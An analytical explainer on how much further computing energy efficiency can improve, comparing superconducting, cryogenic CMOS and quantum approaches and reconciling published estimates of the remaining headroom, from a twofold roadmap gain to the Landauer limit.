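Low temperature doesn't save energy by itself. A reliable switch needs an energy many times kT, and cooling it from 300 to 4 kelvin reduces kT by a factor of 75. But each joule of heat released at 4 kelvin requires at least 75 joules in total, including refrigeration, which cancels the gain. Frank makes the same point about the Landauer limit, which depends on the temperature of the surroundings that finally receive the heat.

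Superconductors therefore need another advantage, and the best candidate is their wires, which carry pulses with almost no loss. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) cites a cable link that uses 5 femtojoules per bit. Cooling the link with a large refrigeration plant raises the total to 1.8 picojoules per bit, about a third of the energy used by a copper link between GPUs.

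### Large devices and little memory

Superconducting circuits take up a lot of space. Kundu and colleagues at imec expect about 4 million junctions per square millimeter, compared with about 170 million transistors at the 5-nanometer node. Their memory cell is 89 times as large as an SRAM cell. At the planned density of 4 megabytes per square centimeter, the earlier 70-billion-weight model would need 1.75 square meters of chips.

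Junctions are hard to pack closely because nearly every one needs an inductor, a length of wire that stores magnetic energy. Lowering the current saves energy but requires a larger inductor. Supplying the current is also difficult, since 2 million junctions powered in parallel would need 244 amperes. By Tolpygo's count, the number of junctions in the largest working circuits doubled only every 4.5 years and had reached about 100,000 by 2016. An earlier forecast was for a million by 2005.

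Most designs therefore keep their main memory in semiconductor chips, which work at around a volt. Mustafa and Köse describe junction circuits that amplify the 1-millivolt pulses to tens or hundreds of millivolts, but these circuits run at only a few gigahertz. Cables to warmer equipment also conduct heat into the cold chamber. The cooling and connecting equipment uses far more energy than the junctions, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026).

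### imec's shoebox and its successors

imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* proposes a stack of 100 boards, about the size of a shoebox, that would do 20 × 10^18 operations per second in a 16-bit format. The boards would produce 1 kilowatt of heat, and the whole system would draw 500 kilowatts. That is 40 trillion operations per joule, or 17 times the B200's FP16 rating. Silicon Semiconductor reports imec's claim of a 100-fold advantage over a 7-nanometer system, but the advantage over Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 works out to about 50-fold.

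A one-kilowatt heat budget is tight because it allows only 0.05 femtojoules per operation. Kundu and colleagues' multiplier has about 8,000 junctions. If half of them switch in each cycle, and each switch takes 2 × 10^-20 joules, as imec estimates, arithmetic alone takes 0.04 femtojoules per operation. That leaves a fifth of the budget for memory and communication. With Tolpygo's average switching energy, arithmetic would take ten times the whole budget. imec's figure also implies a current of about 10 microamperes per junction, but Tolpygo thought that average critical currents below about 50 microamperes would substantially harm reliability and manufacturing yield.

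In a separate simulation, Kundu and colleagues compared 64 superconducting processors with 64 H100s. The superconducting system trained language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast and ran them 9 to 11 times as fast. These gains assume each processor has 16 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but the link in the baseline design supplies only 0.47. In the simulation, cutting bandwidth from 32 to 0.5 terabytes per second made text generation 17 times slower, which could cancel the advantage. Nvidia's Rubin GPU already has 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The study includes no breakdown of power use.

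imec has built working superconducting wires, junctions and capacitors with standard 300-millimeter factory equipment, but the complete computer exists only as a design. Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, who worked on the technology at imec, are on the founding team of Snowcap Compute, which launched in June 2025 with $23 million. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that the company expected 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips, including cooling. It planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. On December 1, 2026, imec announced an investment in another startup, Great Sky, whose chips would combine superconducting analog circuits with CMOS and communicate by single photons. According to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, the partners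 still have to develop proof-of-concept chips.

### Slower switching saves more

Adiabatic superconducting logic has a stronger case on energy. It stores a bit in one of two energy wells and changes the shape of the wells gradually, which recovers most of the signal's energy, as in other reversible circuits. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) reports tests at 5 gigahertz in which these circuits used about 10^-20 joules. Including the energy to run a large cooling plant, the total is 3.5 × 10^-18 joules, about 1/28 of the energy used by the best CMOS gates.

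The lowest figures come from simulations. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019) reports that numerical studies found switching energies below kT. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) modeled a chip with a billion devices and realistic manufacturing variation. Erasing a bit took about 7 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin, or 34 times the room-temperature limit when the energy used by a large cooling plant is included. But the chip would do about a thousandth as much computing per unit of area as ordinary superconducting logic, which already takes up too much space.

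Memory may benefit sooner. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated 5 times the minimum energy to flip. Its claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a million-fold before cooling, or about 2,800-fold if cooling multiplies its energy use by 352. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would need less energy for cooling. Cai, LeFebvre and colleagues (2023), in *High-Temperature Superconductor Quantum Flux Parametron for Energy Efficient Logic*, showed that such a logic device operates correctly at 25 kelvin, where an ideal refrigerator needs only 11 joules of energy to remove each joule of heat.

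### Ordinary transistors in liquid nitrogen

CMOS chips also work at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, changing a transistor's current tenfold takes 15 millivolts instead of the 60 needed at room temperature, so the chip can run at a lower voltage. If designers could reduce every voltage in proportion to the temperature, the supply voltage would fall from 0.7 to 0.18 volts and the switching energy would fall by a factor of 15.

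An ideal refrigerator at this temperature uses 2.9 joules to remove each joule of heat, and one with 30 percent of ideal efficiency uses 9.7. Each joule used by the chip then requires 10.7 joules in total, so the 15-fold saving shrinks to 1.4-fold. At about 0.21 volts, the chip and its refrigerator would together use as much energy as the chip does at room temperature. At 0.3 volts, they would use twice as much.

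Reaching 0.2 volts would be difficult because differences between transistors don't shrink with temperature. In the earlier example, the highest threshold on a large chip was 0.13 volts above average. Speed is the better reason to cool CMOS, since wires conduct better and leakage almost disappears. At the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting, IBM reported that nanosheet transistors performed nearly twice as well at 77 kelvin as at room temperature. DRAM also needs less refreshing when cold, and imec's superconducting design keeps its main memory at 77 kelvin.

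### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits gives only n ordinary bits and destroys the combination. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel so that a measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for a limited set of problems. The largest known speedups are for tasks such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps instead of N, a quadratic speedup.

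Neural networks are a poor match for quantum computers because they use so much data. In principle, 37 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent 70 billion weights, but loading arbitrary weights takes about as many operations as there are weights. At 10 microseconds each, loading them one after another would take eight days, and measurement would then destroy the loaded state. A Rubin GPU reads the same weights in 3.6 milliseconds. Parallel loading would be faster but would need a quantum memory with billions of components. Reading the output is slow too, because estimating a value to within 1 percent typically takes about 10,000 repetitions.

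### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Suppose a quantum computer needs N steps of duration t_q, and an ordinary computer needs N² steps of duration t_c. They take equally long when N = t_q/t_c, so the break-even time is

t_q²/t_c.

In *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (2021), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated that an early error-corrected quantum computer would take about 170 microseconds to run a Toffoli gate, the reversible version of AND. A step that needs 100 of these gates would take 17 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor core might do the same step in 33 nanoseconds. With a quadratic speedup, from N² steps to N, the quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to break even with one core, and for ten months to break even with 3,000 cores working in parallel. With a quartic speedup, from N⁴ steps to N, it would break even with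 the 3,000 cores in about 20 seconds.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assumed a much better quantum computer, with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and 10-microsecond operations. It would do about 10,000 FP16 operations per second, compared with roughly 200 trillion for one A100. By the formula above, a quadratic speedup would break even after 23 days if each step contained one FP16 operation, and after 63 years if each contained 1,000. The machine could take in at most about 1 gigabit of data per second, 150,000 times less than Rubin's memory delivers. They concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough and that quantum computers suit problems with little data and a lot of computation.

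These break-even times depend heavily on hardware, because making quantum operations ten times faster shortens them a hundredfold. But even with faster operations, a quantum computer would still have to load a neural network's weights.

### Error correction

Quantum operations are slow mainly because qubits make frequent errors. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly without measuring the stored information. In December 2024 Google reported a logical qubit made from 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.14 percent per cycle of about a microsecond. Each step up in code size roughly halved the error rate. If that trend continued, an error rate of one in 10 billion would take about 5,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so Hoefler and colleagues' machine would need about 50 million. Better physical qubits or more compact codes would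 reduce that total.

In November 2025 Quantinuum announced 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical qubits. The machine uses trapped ions, which are slower than superconducting qubits. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM planned a machine for 2029 with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations. Loading 70 billion weights once would take 700 times as many operations. *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026) reported that nobody yet knows which technology future quantum computers will use.

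### Quantum machine learning

Hopes for quantum machine learning grew after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for linear equations in 2009. Its running time can grow with the logarithm of the number of equations, an exponential speedup over ordinary methods. But the speedup applies only if the data is already in quantum form, the equations are well behaved, and a summary of the solution is enough.

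In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash used related methods in an algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any classical one then known. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential advantage. The quantum algorithm had assumed a data structure that made the data easy to load, and Tang showed that a classical computer with similar access could sample the important entries without reading the rest. Tang's method works when a few patterns explain most of the data. It does not cover every problem the 2009 algorithm can solve, and a smaller quantum speedup may remain.

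Some quantum advantages in learning have mathematical support. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2021) constructed a classification task that a quantum computer can learn efficiently but an ordinary computer can't, provided that a problem used in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. The data were designed for the proof, though, and don't resemble text or images. Data from quantum experiments are a more practical case, because the quantum states don't have to be loaded from ordinary memory. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) used up to 40 qubits to show that processing several copies of a quantum state together can exponentially reduce the number of experiments needed for some tasks.

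The evidence is much less favorable to quantum models on ordinary data. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) simulated 12 popular quantum models on small classification tasks and found that standard classical models generally did better. Removing entanglement, the quantum links between qubits, often left the quantum models' accuracy unchanged or improved it. Such small tests can't show how larger quantum models would perform, but they give no sign of an advantage on the data today's AI systems use.

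## How much improvement is left?

Published estimates of the remaining improvement range from a factor of two to a factor of a million. They are hard to compare because some measure the energy a logic gate uses and others measure the speed of a chip or the amount of computing a dollar buys. They also differ in which technologies they consider.

### A model of the best possible CMOS chip

The most detailed estimate is the 2023 model by Ho and colleagues. It adds up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

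energy per FLOP = Q × n + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and n is the number of transistors that switch. C is a wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the supply voltage. The model uses 4-bit numbers, which give the highest limit. It covers only conventional chips, which compute digitally and turn their signal energy into heat, so it excludes reversible, analog and optical machines.

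| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Earlier estimates of the minimum |
| Transistors switched | 30–3,000 | A 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of it active, up to one with ten times the circuitry |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2–2 pF/cm | Up to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5–38 nm |
| Wires charged | 30–3,000 | One per transistor switched |
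| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 V | Up to the industry roadmap's forecast |

If every quantity is at the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. This is twice the energy that the midpoints give, because either the transistor energy or the wire energy usually comes out high and makes up most of the total. The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The wire energy is the more uncertain of the two, and multiplying out its ranges gives limits between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, although the paper prints 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18.

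The optimistic ends of several estimates look out of reach. At a switching energy of 3 × 10^-20 joules, about 7 kT, thermal motion would cause an error about once in 1,400 attempts. Replacing the insulator with air could cut wire capacitance at most fourfold, not tenfold. A gate pitch of 2.5 nanometers is far below the 39 nanometers that imec plans for 2038.

### How low can the supply voltage go?

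Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, and lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut it 12-fold. In theory, an inverter can still tell 0 from 1 at a voltage of

2 × (kT/e) × ln 2 = 36 millivolts,

where e is the charge of an electron. But at 36 millivolts even an ideal transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that the error correction needed to cope with this would cancel the savings.

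The voltage that uses the least energy is higher, because a chip slows down as its voltage falls and its transistors then leak for longer during each operation. If a clock cycle lasts as long as a signal takes to pass through n gates, and a fraction α of the gates switch in each cycle, the energy per gate per cycle is roughly

αCV² + nCV² × (I_off/I_on),

where C is now the capacitance of one gate and its wire, and I_off and I_on are a transistor's currents when off and on. For n = 20 and α = 0.1, the minimum is at about 0.15 volts with ideal transistors and 0.23 volts with transistors that need 90 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Ho and colleagues cite a more detailed study of a 16-bit multiplier that found a minimum near 0.2 volts.

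Another paper argues that transistors need at least 0.5 volts in practice: 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts to deliver enough current. Differences between transistors also favor a higher voltage. Nvidia's research chip ran slightly below 0.5 volts, at 0.46. Working below 0.3 volts at a useful speed would probably require the new kind of transistor that *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* calls for.

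The low end of the model's voltage range, 0.1 volts, is therefore optimistic, especially because the model leaves out leakage. Raising the low end to 0.2 volts and fixing the gate pitch at 39 nanometers would make the wires use about eight times as much energy at the middle of the ranges. That would lower the overall estimate by a factor of roughly three to five.

### The 207-fold headline

Ho and colleagues concluded that energy efficiency had a 50 percent chance of levelling off before it improved another 207-fold. Their baseline was the H100, which does 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule. To compare it with a 4-bit limit, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for FP16 is a sixteenth of the limit for FP4. Their summary of the paper gives a range of 50- to 1,000-fold, about one standard deviation on either side.

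The table applies the same rule to FP8 and adds Rubin, using the speeds in NVIDIA's datasheet and the 1,800 watts per GPU that the datasheet assumes. All speeds exclude the gains from skipping zeros.

| Format | Model's limit (FLOP per joule) | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | Room left from H100 | Room left from Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 207× | 130× |
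| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 420× | 120× |
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | – | 1.9 × 10^13 | – | 240× |

The gap is 470-fold for a chip that does a round 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, and about 340-fold for a whole 100-megawatt Rubin data center, based on NVIDIA's specification. The choice of format matters because real chips don't follow the square rule. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, while the rule predicts 16 times.

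A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs, that would take about 21 years, or until about 2043. At the two-year doubling time of leading accelerators, it would take about 15 years. Between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency doubled about every 2.3 years in the FP8 number format, but in FP16 it rose at a rate of one doubling every six years, because Nvidia has designed its newer chips mainly to speed up shorter formats.

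The model also leaves out off-chip memory. At 6.7 picojoules per bit, fetching one 4-bit number from HBM4 takes 27 picojoules, the same energy as 126,000 operations at the model's limit. If a program does 1,000 operations for each number it fetches, memory adds 27 femtojoules to every operation. Rubin at full speed uses 51 femtojoules per operation in total, so perfecting the arithmetic alone would improve efficiency about twofold, not 240-fold. Getting close to the model's limit would require programs to reuse data far more, or memory to improve as much as the arithmetic.

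### The roadmap's factor of two

The industry's 2022 roadmap is much more pessimistic. As Frank reads it, gates will become only about twice as efficient over 15 years, or less than 5 percent a year. Frank and Edwards calculate that the roadmap's chips could do 14.6 times as much work per unit of area by 2037, but only by producing about seven times as much heat. To avoid the extra heat, the clock would have to slow from 3.18 gigahertz to 440 megahertz.

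Frank and Edwards estimate that the remaining gain is 2- to 12-fold, depending on how far the voltage can be lowered. The 12-fold figure combines the roadmap's twofold gain with a sixfold gain from lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.245 volts. They also estimate that thermal noise will become a problem after about an eightfold improvement.

TSMC's promises suggest that the twofold figure is too low. The power savings it promises for N2 and A14 would together give a 1.9- to 2-fold gain over N3 by 2028, nine years before the roadmap's end date. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a faster transistor can match the old speed at a lower voltage. Still, both can be right only if progress nearly stops after A14. Frank has also been pessimistic before, suggesting in a 2004 talk that conventional CMOS might have only about one order of magnitude of improvement left.

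Computers can improve by more than the twofold gain in gates, because system design can improve too. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the fastest of 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, of which better devices account for a factor of 200 and better system design for a factor of 208. If design kept improving at that rate for 15 years, it would contribute another factor of 24, which combined with the twofold gain in gates would make the total nearly 50-fold. But design gains in accelerators have already slowed, so 50-fold is probably too high for a forecast based on the roadmap's gates.

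### Six orders of magnitude to the Landauer limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives two estimates of how much chip technology can still improve. The first, about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, comes from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their estimate.

The second figure, the gap to the Landauer limit, is about six orders of magnitude. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must lose about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with 10^13 today.

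Real multipliers erase many more bits than the theoretical minimum. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, counted about 140 gates that lose information in a standard 4-bit multiplier. At up to two bits per gate, one multiplication erases up to about 280 bits, compared with a minimum of 5. The number of bits erased grows with the square of the number length, so an 8-bit multiplier would erase up to about 1,100. These estimates are somewhat high, since an AND gate with random inputs loses only 1.19 bits.

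A conventional circuit also uses more than the Landauer limit for each bit, because it turns all the energy of a reliable switch, roughly 63 kT, into heat. The table shows how each correction changes Forethought's figure.

| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Energy per bit | FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 63 kT | 4 × 10^17 | 4.6 |
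| 1,100 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^17 | 4.5 |
| 1,100 | 63 kT | 3 × 10^15 | 2.5 |

The two corrections reduce the estimated remaining improvement from six orders of magnitude to two and a half, close to the limit for conventional chips. Reaching six would require a machine that recovers nearly all of its signal energy and erases almost as few bits as possible when multiplying. Such a machine would be mostly reversible, and Forethought notes that reversible computing could go beyond the Landauer limit anyway.

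### Gains per chip

A chip can get faster without getting more efficient. Rubin does four times as many FP16 operations per second as the H100 but draws 2.6 times the power, so it does only 1.6 times as many per joule.

*Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) forecasts that GPUs will reach a ceiling of 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 operations per second each between 2027 and 2035. Its model, fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs, predicts speed from transistor size and number of cores. The forecast assumes that transistors will stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometers, and that cores cannot get much simpler than the simplest so far.

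Current chips are in that range. Rubin does 1.3 × 10^14 FP32 operations per second, and Epoch AI lists AMD's MI325X, from 2024, at 1.6 × 10^14. The top of the range is only six to eight times higher. But the model excludes the circuits that multiply whole matrices, which perform most AI computation, and it doesn't allow for stacked chips. Rubin is about 270 times as fast in FP4 as in ordinary FP32, so the ceiling has little bearing on AI performance.

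The model also treats node names as real lengths, which would make a 0.7-nanometer node eight times as dense as a 2-nanometer one. imec plans only a 1.9-fold density gain between those nodes, which it calls A7 and N2. Epoch AI cites a more optimistic 2021 estimate by the blogger Veedrac that density could rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether chips can be stacked cheaply.

### Gains per dollar

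Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that, for machine-learning GPUs, speed per chip doubled every 2.3 years, computing per dollar every 2.1 years and computing per joule every 3.0 years. The limit on one of these measures is a poor guide to the limits on the others. For example, Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so eliminating the electricity would cut the total cost by only 9 percent.

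If chips became almost free, the price of electricity would limit how much computation a dollar buys. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 10^22 FP16 operations at the model's efficiency limit. That is about 2,200 times as many operations as a dollar buys on an H100 running at its peak.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also give a limit of 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, but this is apparently the total number of operations one of their best GPUs would do in three years, not divided by its price. At the H100's price of $30,000, the limit would be about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FP32 operations per dollar.

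Ajeya Cotra (2020) made the most optimistic cost estimate that Ho and colleagues cite. Cotra expected computing per dollar to level off after improving about a million-fold from 2020, counting gains from specialization and cheaper production as well as better transistors. At today's electricity prices, a gain that large would require much shorter number formats or a technology outside Ho and colleagues' model.

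### What companies and governments are aiming for

AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* sets a 2030 target of 20 times as much AI work per joule as a 2024 rack of its MI300X chips. Reaching it requires improving by 65 percent a year. AMD scores each rack on delivered arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and bandwidth between chips, then divides by power. In 2026 AMD reported a fourfold gain, ahead of the roughly threefold it had planned, although part of the result came from modeling.

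Part of the gain comes from shorter number formats. AMD assumes that the share of inference done in 16-bit numbers fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 15 percent in 2026, while the share done in 4-bit numbers (FP4) rose from zero to 40 percent. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, this shift alone makes inference arithmetic about 1.75 times as fast. AMD also expects 2 racks in 2030 to replace 570 from 2024, but energy use to fall only 20-fold. Each new rack would do 285 times as much work and draw about 14 times as much power.

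The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (2024) sets a goal of improving computing's energy efficiency 1,000-fold over 20 years, or doubling it every two years. The goal includes gains from software, packaging and new kinds of devices, and the roadmap states that no single technology will be enough. The department and 65 other organizations have pledged to pursue this goal, but it is not an estimate of what physics allows.

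### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it measures | Baseline | Room left | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap, read by Frank | Gate efficiency | 2022 | 2× by 2037 | Planned transistors at normal voltage |
| Frank and Edwards | Gate efficiency | 2022 | 2–12× by the 2030s | Voltage as low as 0.245 V |
| Ho and colleagues | FP16 operations per joule | H100 | 207× | Conventional CMOS, no off-chip memory |
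| Forethought | 8-bit operations per joule | 10^13 | About 10^6× | Landauer limit, 10 erasures |
| Epoch AI | FP32 speed per GPU | Rubin | Up to 8× | No matrix circuits or stacking |
| Veedrac | Transistor density | 2021 | 20–100× | Higher end needs stacking |
| Cotra | Computing per dollar | 2020 | About 10^6× | Includes cheaper production |
| AMD | Work per joule in a rack | 2024 | 20× by 2030 | Company target, shorter formats |
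| U.S. Department of Energy | Efficiency of microelectronics | 2022 | 1,000× in 20 years | Goal, includes software |

The estimates that seem furthest apart, the roadmap's twofold gain and Ho and colleagues' 207-fold gain, are consistent with the same formula for the energy of a wire, C × L × V². In the roadmap's projections, voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts, gate pitch shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometers and capacitance per centimeter stays the same. Those changes would cut the energy 1.7-fold, close to the twofold gain Frank reads from the roadmap.

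At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a wire uses about 127 times less energy than in the H100. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts reduces the energy by a factor of 8, shorter wires by 5 and lower capacitance by 3. These reductions might be possible if manufacturers overcame obstacles for which they have no firm plans, whereas the roadmap describes what they plan to build by 2037.

Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* distinguishes tight limits, which hold back progress, from loose ones, which are too far away to matter. By that standard, the Landauer limit is loose for conventional chips. The supply voltage and the energy of moving data are much tighter limits. Markov notes that wires and repeaters alone use 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy. Estimates that include the supply voltage and data movement leave the least room for improvement.
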